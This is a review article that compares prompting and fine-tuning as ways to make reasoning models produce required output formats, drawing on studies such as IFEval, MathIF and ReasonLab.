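# Prompting versus fine-tuning as ways to make reasoning models produce a required output format

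## Reasoning models, output formats and the means of steering them

Language models write free text, but much of the software built on them needs text in a fixed format, such as a JSON object (a plain-text record with named fields), a list with a set number of items, or a reply under a word limit. Developers can ask for the format in the prompt, train the model to produce it, or have the software that runs the model enforce it. The choice is harder with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Several studies report that these models follow formatting instructions less reliably than the ordinary models they came from.

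A program that checks arithmetic homework might send a word problem to a model and expect a JSON object with two fields, "reasoning" and "answer", so that it can read off the number. If the model solves the problem correctly but adds a friendly sentence before the object and an offer of further help after it, the program will try to parse the whole reply as JSON, fail on the first sentence and stop with an error.

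In a very similar test, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026, *When Correct Isn't Usable*) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers directly, for the same two fields on 1,319 grade-school word problems. With a short hand-written prompt, the model got 95.7% of the problems right, but a JSON parser could read none of its replies because the JSON was inside a markdown fence, the lines of three backticks used to display code in a chat window.

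Code fences may well cause more format failures than added prose does. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a JSON specification in the prompt and sorted 1,126 failed replies by cause. Of these, 60.5% opened with a code fence and 0.8% with prose. One small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced nearly all the fenced replies, so the first figure reflects that model more than the group as a whole. When Verma stripped the fences, 48.0% of the fenced replies passed, and most of the rest also broke a length limit.

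### How a reasoning model differs from an ordinary one

An ordinary model replies to a prompt directly unless the user asks it to reason step by step first, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model is trained to write out these steps without being asked. It produces a reasoning trace, usually set off by special markers, followed by the final answer, which the user or program reads. The "reasoning" field in the homework example is part of the final answer, so a reasoning model would fill it in after working through the problem in the trace.

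*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-documented account of the training. Newer models have long since overtaken R1, but many of the format studies test it or models derived from it. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero using only rewards. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program scored each attempt, giving equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the working-out sat between the right markers. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer.

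R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training by having the model imitate a few thousand long traces written in a readable, conversational style. It then rewarded the model for correct answers, trained it by imitation again with ordinary writing tasks included, and finished with a round of rewards that also covered general helpfulness. DeepSeek also trained smaller "distilled" models to reproduce R1's reasoning.

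The "format reward" in this recipe checks only the markers around the trace. An R1-Zero attempt would have lost no reward for ignoring a user's word limit or using capitals where the user had forbidden them.

### Four means of steering

Prompting is the cheapest way to steer a model's output format. A developer can only describe the format (zero-shot prompting) or also include worked examples of input and output (few-shot prompting). Many systems also check each reply and, if it fails, send it back to the model with the error message. Verma allowed up to three such retries at each step of a three-step task, and 948 of 973 runs finished even though 28.2% of individual attempts failed. The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. Galeone and colleagues got replies that were both correct and readable on 95.2% of problems after an automatic procedure rewrote the GPT-4o prompt over several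 rounds.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer collects prompts with ideal replies and trains the model to make each ideal reply more probable, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, and *LoRA* (2021) introduced a popular alternative, the low-rank adapter. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor and training changes only $B$ and $A$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, thin matrices of rank 16 hold about 131,000 numbers, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the original. Performance seems to suffer little. In the experiments behind Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples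 and fell behind only when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no ideal replies, only a program that can tell a good reply from a bad one. That suits formats well, since a JSON parser is such a program. In the method DeepSeek used, the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and each reply's reward $r_i$ becomes an "advantage" relative to the group:

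$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 replies parse and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the successes more likely. If no reply parses, all 16 rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. The method can therefore strengthen a format that the model already produces occasionally, but it struggles to teach one that the model never produces. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the method its name, applied it to formatting constraints as well as mathematics, and *VerIF* (2025) added a reasoning model's judgement to the program's checks. Low-rank adapters also work with this method. Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1, and attributes this to how little information a pass-or-fail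 reward provides per reply.

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model is writing, without changing the prompt or the weights. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software blocks those that would break the format. OpenAI offers this as a feature and promises in its *Structured Outputs* documentation that replies will always fit the developer's JSON schema, a formal description of the permitted fields and values. With a reasoning model, the software can leave the reasoning trace unconstrained and start blocking tokens only when the final answer begins, as Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) did in some of their tests in *The Format Tax*. The guarantee covers only rules the schema can express. JSON Schema cannot express, for instance, a rule that one field must state the number of items in another, as Verma points out, so a program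 still has to check it afterwards.

### How researchers measure compliance

Most studies of format compliance use IFEval or a test modelled on it. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. To avoid needing human graders or a second model as judge, they included only constraints that a short program can check. The test has 541 prompts, each containing one or more of 25 types of constraint, such as valid JSON, no commas, all lower case, an exact closing phrase, and a minimum or maximum number of words.

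The test has a strict and a loose score. Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring checks eight versions, and the reply passes if any of them does. The eight are the original and every combination of three edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, dropping the first line and dropping the last line. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of valid JSON after an opening line such as "Sure, here is the answer:", which fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring. Loose scoring passes replies with trivial slips, but it can also pass replies with real ones, since a reply that overruns its word limit may fit once its first line is removed. Only the strict score is meaningful for the homework program.

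Researchers also choose whether to count prompts or single constraints. In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring. In the same replies, it met 83.6% of single constraints under strict scoring and 85.4% under loose scoring. Most of the gap between 76.9% and 85.4% therefore comes from counting constraints instead of prompts, and the rest from the looser check. This makes it risky to compare figures across papers. *DeepSeek-R1* and *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) both happen to report 83.3% for R1, but the first figure is for whole prompts under strict scoring and the second is for single constraints under loose scoring.

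Scores from within one study are more informative. DeepSeek ran IFEval at each stage of its training, using strict scoring of whole prompts. R1-Zero scored 46.6%, but this is weak evidence that its training made it less obedient, because it started from a model that had never had instruction training. The version trained only to imitate the starter traces scored 71.7%. The score rose to 72.0% after rewards for reasoning, 78.1% after a second round of imitation and 83.3% after a final, more general round of rewards. Nearly all of the gain came from the last two stages, which went beyond rewards for correct reasoning. DeepSeek still listed structured output among R1's weaknesses.

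A high IFEval score can also reflect familiarity with its 25 types of constraint. The *Tulu 3* team wrote 52 new constraints to test this, and their 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on IFEval but 24.3% on the new set. Some of the new constraints are plainly harder (one requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet), so the gap reflects both difficulty and unfamiliarity. Researchers still use IFEval in 2026, but often alongside the harder IFBench, which has 58 types of constraint. For example, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports both.

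When a prompt carries several constraints, two further terms are useful. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, define them for MathIF, their set of mathematics problems with formatting constraints attached. Hard accuracy gives a reply 1 if it meets all $n$ constraints and 0 otherwise. Soft accuracy gives it the share that it meets. With $\mathbb{I}(C_i)$ equal to 1 when the reply meets constraint $i$ and 0 when it does not:

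$$\text{Hard} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(C_i), \qquad \text{Soft} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(C_i)$$

Suppose a prompt asks for at most 100 words, no commas and only lower-case letters, and the reply is under 100 words and all in lower case but contains a comma. The reply meets two of the three constraints, so its hard accuracy is 0 and its soft accuracy is 0.67. Averaged over many prompts, the gap between the two scores widens as the number of constraints grows. A model that meets each of three constraints 80% of the time, independently, has a soft accuracy of 0.80 and a hard accuracy of 0.51.

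### Format, correctness and the trace

None of these scores measures whether the answer is right. Format compliance is the share of outputs that meet the stated constraints, and task accuracy is the share whose content is correct. GPT-4o with the hand-written prompt had a task accuracy of 95.7% and a format compliance of zero. Enforcing a format can also reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to Qwen3-32B, an open model with an optional reasoning trace, which they switched off. It solved 84.4% of the problems when it could answer freely, but 12.7 percentage points fewer when constrained decoding forced its replies into JSON. This drop is the format cost, or "format tax" in their phrase, defined as task accuracy without a format requirement minus task accuracy with one.

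To measure fairly how much a required format harms reasoning, a study has to look for the answer even in malformed replies, as Lee and colleagues did. If it marks every unreadable reply as wrong, it combines formatting failures with reasoning failures and cannot tell them apart. The combined figure is the useful one for someone running the homework program, because a correct answer that the program cannot read is useless to them.

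An instruction to a reasoning model can apply to the final answer, the reasoning trace, or both. "Use no commas" normally applies only to the answer, and a checker that also read the trace would fail almost every reply. "Reply in French" is less clear, since the user may not care what language the model reasons in. Developers sometimes do care about the trace. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in its trace that were in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance. A model may follow instructions about its answer well but follow instructions about its trace badly, and a single compliance score can hide this.

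Researchers disagree about why the failures happen and which remedy to try first. Fu and colleagues argue that training a model to reason tends to make it worse at following instructions. Those who favour prompting hold that clearer instructions, well-chosen examples and retries can recover much of the loss without changing the weights. Advocates of fine-tuning argue that a format an application always needs should be trained into the model, using example replies or rewards from a checker. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, instead recommends that a model near the limit of its ability "think first, format later". Lee and colleagues test a version of this called two-pass formatting, in which the model answers freely and a second call puts the answer into the required format.

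## The case that training for reasoning weakens instruction-following

Fu and colleagues make the fullest case that there is a tradeoff between a model's reasoning and its instruction-following. They argue that both common ways of training a model to reason (imitating example traces and reinforcement learning) make it less likely to follow a user's instructions, and that long traces reduce instruction-following further when the model answers. They first released the paper in May 2025 and made the same claims in the abstract of the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

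### A test built from mathematics problems

IFEval consists mostly of everyday writing requests, so a model trained heavily on mathematics might do badly on it just because the material is unfamiliar. Fu and colleagues built MathIF to rule out that explanation. They took 90 problems from each of four collections, ranging from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions, added 60 from the AIME competition, and attached constraints to all 420. The prompts are split evenly among those with one, two and three constraints. The 15 constraints cover length, wording, layout, and how the reply begins or ends. A short program can check each of them, and none involves JSON.

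*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) shows two replies to a typical MathIF prompt. The prompt asks for the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by $x^2-1$, in lower-case letters only. OpenThinker2-32B, a reasoning model, found the correct remainder, $-13x+3$, but broke the lower-case rule by starting its sentences with capitals and calling the remainder $R(x)$. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the non-reasoning model it was trained from, kept to lower case but got the wrong answer, $-8x+3$.

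None of the 23 reasoning models that Fu and colleagues tested followed instructions well. The best, Qwen3-14B, had a hard accuracy of 50.71%, or 213 of the 420 prompts. Size was a poor predictor of accuracy, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 41.43% and Qwen3-4B scored 44.05%. Most models followed instructions much less well on harder problems. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 71.11% on the grade-school problems and 20.00% on AIME. OlympicCoder-32B was an exception, scoring 36.67% on the grade-school problems and 38.33% on AIME.

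These scores alone cannot show that reasoning training weakened instruction-following, because Fu and colleagues did not run general-purpose ordinary models on MathIF for comparison. Tang and colleagues did, and the ordinary models from which eight reasoning models were trained averaged 50.1%, about the same as Qwen3-14B. MathIF is therefore hard for ordinary models too. One of its constraints, "all capital letters", is almost impossible to meet, because every prompt also asks for the final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, and the checking program rejects any reply with a lower-case letter in it, including those in "boxed".

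Qwen3-14B also follows instructions much better on everyday prompts than on math problems. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* that the model's final answers met 89.9% of individual constraints on IFEval and 73.0% on MathIF, under loose scoring and excluding MathIF's grade-school problems.

Fu and colleagues see signs of a trade-off in the MathIF results too. They sorted the replies of four of the weaker models by whether the answer was right and whether the reply met its constraints. Replies that did both were rarer than replies that were only correct, and rarer than replies that only met the constraints, which they read as the models sacrificing one goal for the other. But low scores can produce this pattern without any trade-off. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32.14% of the problems and met all the constraints in 27.86% of its replies. If the two were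 independent, about 9% of its replies would succeed at both, 23% would only be correct and 19% would only meet the constraints.

The constraints' effect on correctness is better evidence. Adding them lowered the share of problems solved for 21 of the 23 models, by as much as 23 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (59.76% to 36.43%) and by under 3 for Qwen3-32B. However, *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports similar interference in ordinary models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the drop is not unique to reasoning models.

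### Reasoning models and their parents

A more direct test compares a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from. Fu and colleagues did this for three pairs, using two instruction-following tests, IFEval (scored strictly on whole prompts) and FollowBench (graded with GPT-4o-mini).

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model trained from it | IFEval (%) | FollowBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.38 → 78.74 | 61.82 → 49.26 |
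| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 80.96 → 58.04 | 60.12 → 51.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.03 → 57.11 | 59.14 → 46.70 |

The losses are large and appear on both tests. However, all three reasoning models learned by imitating example traces, without reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the table is evidence only about training by imitation.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with more pairs in October 2026. Eight models trained on mathematical reasoning traces solved 65.0% of the MathIF problems, up from 40.6% for their parent models, but their hard accuracy fell from 50.1% to 21.3% and their IFEval score fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. Eight models trained on coding fell further on IFEval, from 75.0% to 45.1%, so the problem extends beyond mathematics.

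Training for reasoning often improves a model's mathematics too little to make up for the loss in compliance, so the model gives fewer correct answers in the required format. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave a correct answer in the required format on 31.9% of the MathIF prompts, while s1.1-32B, a reasoning model trained from it, did so on 17.6%. The only exception was the smallest pair, in which OpenThinker3-1.5B succeeded on 6.7% of prompts, compared with 3.6% for its parent, which was very weak at mathematics.

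### The training experiment

Published reasoning models differ in their data and training recipes, so Fu and colleagues also trained some themselves. They began with four models from the Qwen2.5 family, two general and two specialised in mathematics, and a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. The training then went as follows:

1. **SFT.** QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote solutions to the problems. The researchers discarded wrong solutions and traces longer than 8,192 tokens, and trained each model to imitate the remaining 18,000.
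2. **SFT, then RL.** They gave the imitation-trained models further training by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers.
3. **RL alone.** They applied the same reinforcement learning to the original models, with no imitation beforehand.
4. **RL with a format reward.** They repeated the third run with an extra reward of 0.1 for using the special markers around the trace.

The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF, with the average score on five mathematics tests in brackets.

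| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 (1.21) | 15.95 (13.59) | 9.28 (18.91) | 9.76 (20.68) |
| SFT | 7.86 (4.20) | 7.86 (23.10) | 7.86 (14.39) | 8.09 (29.11) |
| SFT, then RL | 7.86 (12.54) | 7.62 (32.82) | 7.14 (24.71) | 8.57 (40.65) |
| RL alone | 9.52 (14.58) | 10.48 (28.39) | 8.33 (24.88) | 7.85 (32.61) |
| RL with format reward | 10.95 (11.17) | 14.52 (24.80) | 7.62 (23.95) | 7.86 (32.66) |

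The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit the argument best. Imitation raised its mathematics score by almost ten points but halved its hard accuracy, from 15.95% to 7.86%. Reinforcement learning alone reduced hard accuracy less, to 10.48%. The format reward brought it back up to 14.52% but lowered the mathematics score somewhat.

The other three models are much weaker evidence. They started at 10% or below, and with one reply to each of 420 prompts, chance alone can produce a gap of about four points between two scores near 10%. None of their scores fell that far. Hard accuracy did drop in all 12 runs without the format reward, which is unlikely to be entirely chance. But the eight runs that included imitation all ended between 7.14% and 8.57%, wherever they started. This looks like a floor, because a model that ignores its constraints will still meet a few by accident, such as a ban on a word it had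 no reason to use. All four models were also base versions that had not been through Qwen's instruction training, so they had little instruction-following to lose.

The improvement from the format reward may partly be an artefact of scoring. The published *MathIF* code looks for the marker that closes the trace and checks only what comes after it. If the marker is missing, the code checks the whole output, and any commas or capitals in the working-out count against the model. A model that learns to use the markers can therefore score higher without changing its final answers.

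### Imitation does more harm than reinforcement

Later evidence supports Fu and colleagues on imitation but gives much less support to their claim about reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues compared 11 models trained with reinforcement learning against the distilled versions of R1 they were built on. The average IFEval score went from 42.78% to 42.56% after reinforcement learning, with individual changes between −3.51 and +6.47 points. One of the 11, DeepScaleR-1.5B, scored 2.2 points above its distilled base model on IFEval, but 2.6 points below it in Fu and colleagues' MathIF results.

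Imitation training may have already weakened the distilled models' instruction-following, leaving little room for further decline. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives a cleaner test because it starts from an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning for reasoning lowered that model's IFEval score from 62.4% to 59.8%, and its score on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints in each prompt, by 1.4 points. Both drops are small compared with the average loss of 18.6 points on IFEval that Tang and colleagues found after training models to imitate mathematical traces. DeepSeek also reported that R1's IFEval scores barely changed during the stage that rewarded correct reasoning.

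Researchers call this kind of loss forgetting, and it is not specific to reasoning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning across several datasets, model families and sizes, and found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then performed worse on the task they were being trained for.

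*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Reinforcement learning strengthens every approach the model already uses that leads to a correct answer, so most of its old behaviour survives. Imitation strengthens only the approaches in the examples, so the result depends on how well the teacher's style suits the student. In the paper's experiments, Gemma-3-12B-IT and Qwen3-14B-Base both learned from traces written by Qwen3-32B, and the Gemma model, which is from a different family than the teacher, forgot much more. If this is right, the main danger is copying another model's traces, and a model that learns to reason by reinforcement could avoid most of it. Fu and colleagues allow for this view, noting that added constraints reduced correctness far more in the distilled models than in QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, and suggesting that the limits of supervised fine-tuning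 may be the reason.

The evidence is also limited almost entirely to open-weight models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, many of them research models whose training ended with the reasoning stage. Commercial developers often add more general training after that stage, which can raise compliance, as it did with R1. Their finished models may therefore have recovered much of the instruction-following ability they lost during reasoning training.

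### Long traces and distant instructions

Because forgetting is a change in a model's weights, it cannot explain why the same model complies less in some replies than in others. Li and colleagues report that reasoning step by step before answering can by itself lower compliance. Fu and colleagues divided each model's MathIF replies into six groups by trace length. In all three models they plotted, both hard and soft accuracy fell as traces grew longer.

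Models tend to write longer traces for harder problems, though, and most also comply less on those problems. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Fu and colleagues lengthened the traces artificially. Each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to finish its trace, they added the word "Wait", which made it continue. They did this two to eight times per problem, and soft accuracy fell steadily as the number increased. The problems stayed the same, so difficulty cannot be the cause. The test covered only one small model and the 90 grade-school problems.

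They also changed the length of traces by giving the same 1.5-billion-parameter model more reinforcement learning on mathematics and varying the limit on reply length between runs. Replies over the limit earned no reward, so a low limit taught the model to be brief.

| Limit during training | Hard accuracy (%) | Soft accuracy (%) | Mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
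| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

Soft accuracy falls at every step. Hard accuracy is less regular, and the difference between the shortest and longest limits, 4.8 points or 20 prompts, is about as large as chance could produce. Compliance rose after reinforcement learning on mathematics with the 1,000-token limit, which suggests that the training's effect on compliance depends partly on the length of the traces it rewards.

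Fu and colleagues think the cause is the distance between the constraint in the user's prompt and the final answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in between, and it may attend less to the constraint the further back it is.

If so, repeating the constraint near the answer should help. Fu and colleagues added "Wait" and a copy of the constraint at the end of the trace, then let the model answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, a gain of 65 prompts and far more than chance would explain, but its correctness fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also improved, from 17.14% to 21.66%, while its correctness fell from 31.67% to 22.38%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B had the worst result, gaining less than one point of soft accuracy as its correctness dropped from 51.90% to 30.00%.

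The result is consistent with the distance explanation but does not prove it. Repeating the constraint brings it closer, but the repetition itself might help wherever the second copy goes. A run with both copies in the original prompt would have separated the two effects. The loss of correctness is just as hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues take it as a sign of an inherent trade-off, but "Wait" may simply prompt a model to abandon a correct solution, and they do not report how correctness changes when they add only that word.

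Truncation could also make long traces look worse than they are. Fu and colleagues capped every reply at 16,384 tokens, and a model that reaches the limit in the middle of its trace never gives a final answer. When the MathIF code finds no closing marker, it checks the unfinished trace as if it were the answer. The trace may pass if the constraint is to include a certain keyword, but it will nearly always fail constraints on commas, lower case or a closing phrase. Fu and colleagues do not say how many replies reached the limit, and truncation could explain some of the low scores on AIME.

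However, truncation does not explain the overall loss. Hard accuracy dropped by almost 29 points, but Tang and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for the prompt and reply together, and only 3.73% of their reasoning models' 10,080 MathIF replies reached that limit, fell into repetition or were too long to pass on to another model.

Tang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on how inherent the trade-off is. They gave each reasoning model's answer, along with the original prompt, to the ordinary model it was trained from, and told that model to change only errors and broken requirements. The revised answers had a hard accuracy of 45.8%, compared with 21.3% for the reasoning models alone, and were correct on 64.0% of problems, compared with 65.0%.

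## The case for prompting, and which techniques carry over

Even if training for reasoning weakens instruction-following, reasoning models still respond to well-placed instructions, as Fu and colleagues found when they repeated the constraints. Those who favour prompting argue that reasoning models need different prompts from ordinary ones. Many familiar techniques are meant to make an ordinary model reason, which a reasoning model already does.

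The main prompting techniques are step-by-step requests, role descriptions, scaffolds (fixed procedures made up of several prompts) and few-shot examples. Tests suggest that step-by-step requests and role descriptions do little for a reasoning model's accuracy, and that scaffolds help mainly when they bring in outside information. Examples are harder to judge because they can teach a model how to solve a problem or show it what the output should look like, and most of the tests measured only whether the answers were right.

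### Step-by-step requests

An ordinary model chooses each token based on the text so far, so it can build on intermediate results if it writes them out. If it answers directly, it has to get the answer right without them. A reasoning model already writes out intermediate results in its trace, so asking it to "think step by step" should add little.

An early study, *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 published prompting methods on GPT-4o and o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, in three kinds of programming task. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, a step-by-step plan raised GPT-4o's score from 90.4% to 91.5% and o1-mini's from 93.9% to 94.1%. OpenAI did not let users ask o1-mini for its chain of thought, so Wang and colleagues gave it a plan written by GPT-4o, which makes the o1-mini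 result only indirect evidence.

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, ran a larger test on newer models. They gave eight ordinary models and four open-weight reasoning models about 4,300 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets in fields such as mathematics, physics and medicine. With the direct prompt, which asked only for the letter of the answer, the ordinary models averaged 48.27% and the reasoning models 70.84%. The table shows how many percentage points each technique added or took away.

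| Technique | What the prompt asks for | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Step-by-step thinking | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Chain of thought with a role | The same, "as a reliability engineer" | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Inductive chain of thought | Step-by-step inductive reasoning | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Plan-and-solve | A plan, then a step-by-step answer | +4.61 | −0.51 |
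| Self-analogical | Similar questions of the model's own, then the answer | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Prompt repetition | Nothing new (the direct prompt, repeated) | −1.15 | −0.39 |
| Self-generate | A background document, then the answer | −1.09 | −2.95 |

The five techniques that ask for reasoning all helped the ordinary models, by amounts too similar to rank. None of them helped the reasoning models. The reported significance tests are consistent with a real gain of up to about one point, but not with a gain of four or five.

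The two columns cover different models, so the table does not show the effect of turning on reasoning in a single model. Preet and colleagues measured that separately, using the direct prompt. Turning on built-in reasoning raised accuracy by 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 but by only 2.10 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

The gain for ordinary models also depends on what they do when the prompt asks for a direct answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that many reason anyway. They tested 29 open-weight models with any built-in reasoning switched off. To get a "requested" direct answer, they asked for the final answer without any working. To get a "forced" one, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

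Requested answers were longer than 16 tokens on 43% of the questions in each of two mathematics benchmarks. A second model, acting as judge, found reasoning steps in about two thirds of a sample of these long answers. In those cases, asking for step-by-step reasoning adds less because the model has already done some of that reasoning.

The difference can be large. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning off, was the most accurate model that Ariel and colleagues tested. Asking it to work step by step raised its accuracy on 398 competition mathematics problems by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer who would otherwise just ask for the answer, while the larger better indicates how much the model benefits from written reasoning.

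Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 earlier comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answer. They say the direct prompt in *ReasonLab* also only requests a direct answer, so the paper's gains of four to five points may understate how much reasoning helps ordinary models. Similarly, reasoning models show no gain because they produce a reasoning trace before their "direct" answers, which makes asking them to reason redundant, however valuable the reasoning is.

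### Role descriptions

A role description, such as "You are an expert on software programming", gives the model a viewpoint and a style to imitate. Wang and colleagues tested one on writing one-sentence comments that describe code, a task where style matters. A model graded the comments from 1 to 5. With an expert role, GPT-4o's average rose from 4.14 to 4.44 for Java and from 3.71 to 4.26 for Python, while o1-mini's fell from 4.23 to 3.98 for Java and from 4.12 to 4.04 for Python.

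Assigning a role seems to do little for accuracy in either kind of model. In *ReasonLab*, adding the reliability engineer role to the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for ordinary models and 0.4 for reasoning models, though that role is a poor match for medical questions. Ariel and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who tested six models and found no significant effect from role descriptions in most cases.

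OpenAI nevertheless recommends role definitions again, placing them at the top of its suggested prompt structure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. This need not conflict with the test results if the purpose is tone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends using an explicit personality to shape customer-facing products. None of these tests measured whether a role changes format compliance.

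### Scaffolds and outside information

Scaffolds spread a task over several prompts. In AgentCoder, for example, one prompt produces test cases and another produces the code. A program then runs the tests and returns the errors for the model to fix. Wang and colleagues tried three such scaffolds on HumanEval, then removed the test results and the rounds of correction to measure their effect. The plain prompt scored 90.4% with GPT-4o and 93.9% with o1-mini.

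| Scaffold | GPT-4o with test results (%) | GPT-4o without (%) | o1-mini with test results (%) | o1-mini without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCoder | 96.3 | 87.8 | 95.1 | 89.6 |
| Self-collaboration | 90.9 | 90.2 | 95.7 | 94.1 |
| LDB | 94.5 | 91.5 | 96.3 | 94.4 |

So o1-mini did gain from scaffolds, by 1.2 to 2.4 points, or two to four problems. Almost all of the gain disappeared without the test results, which show whether the model's code works. The prompt alone can't provide that information. For a required format, the counterpart is a parser's error message, which Verma's retries passed back to the model.

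Scaffolds that rely on the model's own output did worse. When Wang and colleagues asked o1-mini to find and correct errors in its code comments, its grades fell to 3.76 for Java and 3.71 for Python, while GPT-4o's rose to 4.42 and 4.46. UniTrans, a scaffold that has the model write its own test cases, lowered o1-mini's accuracy in translating Java into Python from 94.3% to 90.8%. Wang and colleagues checked the tests by hand and found some wrong or incomplete. The background documents in *ReasonLab* may have done harm in the same way, since they gave the model more text to rely on but no new facts.

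Scaffolds also add more running time with a reasoning model, because each call can produce another long trace. LostinTransl, a translation scaffold that feeds back real test results, took 8 to 14 times as long as a plain prompt with o1-mini, but only 2 to 4 times as long with GPT-4o.

### Techniques also age in ordinary models

A technique may stop working because models have improved in general, whether or not they reason before answering. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared an older and a newer non-reasoning model from each of three families. The models wrote 195 Python functions taken from real projects, three times each. The table converts the number of functions that passed their tests into percentage-point changes from the plain prompt.

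| Model | Two examples | Step-by-step request | Request plus right and wrong worked examples | Request to reason in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| Mistral-Large | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 | −1.7 |

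The trend differs by model family, with plain examples becoming less useful from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o but more useful from the older Qwen model to the newer one. The Mistral pair is hard to interpret because the newer model has 123 billion parameters and the older one has 7 billion. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt their prompts to each model family and generation.

In all three newer models, both kinds of prompt with examples improved the results, while both kinds that only asked for reasoning made them slightly worse. The changes are small (five points is about ten functions), so no single figure is strong evidence. Still, examples seem to keep helping newer models, while requests to reason no longer do.

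### What accuracy tests leave out

A technique that does not improve accuracy could still improve or harm format compliance. Most of these studies could not have detected either effect because they repaired or removed badly formatted replies before scoring.

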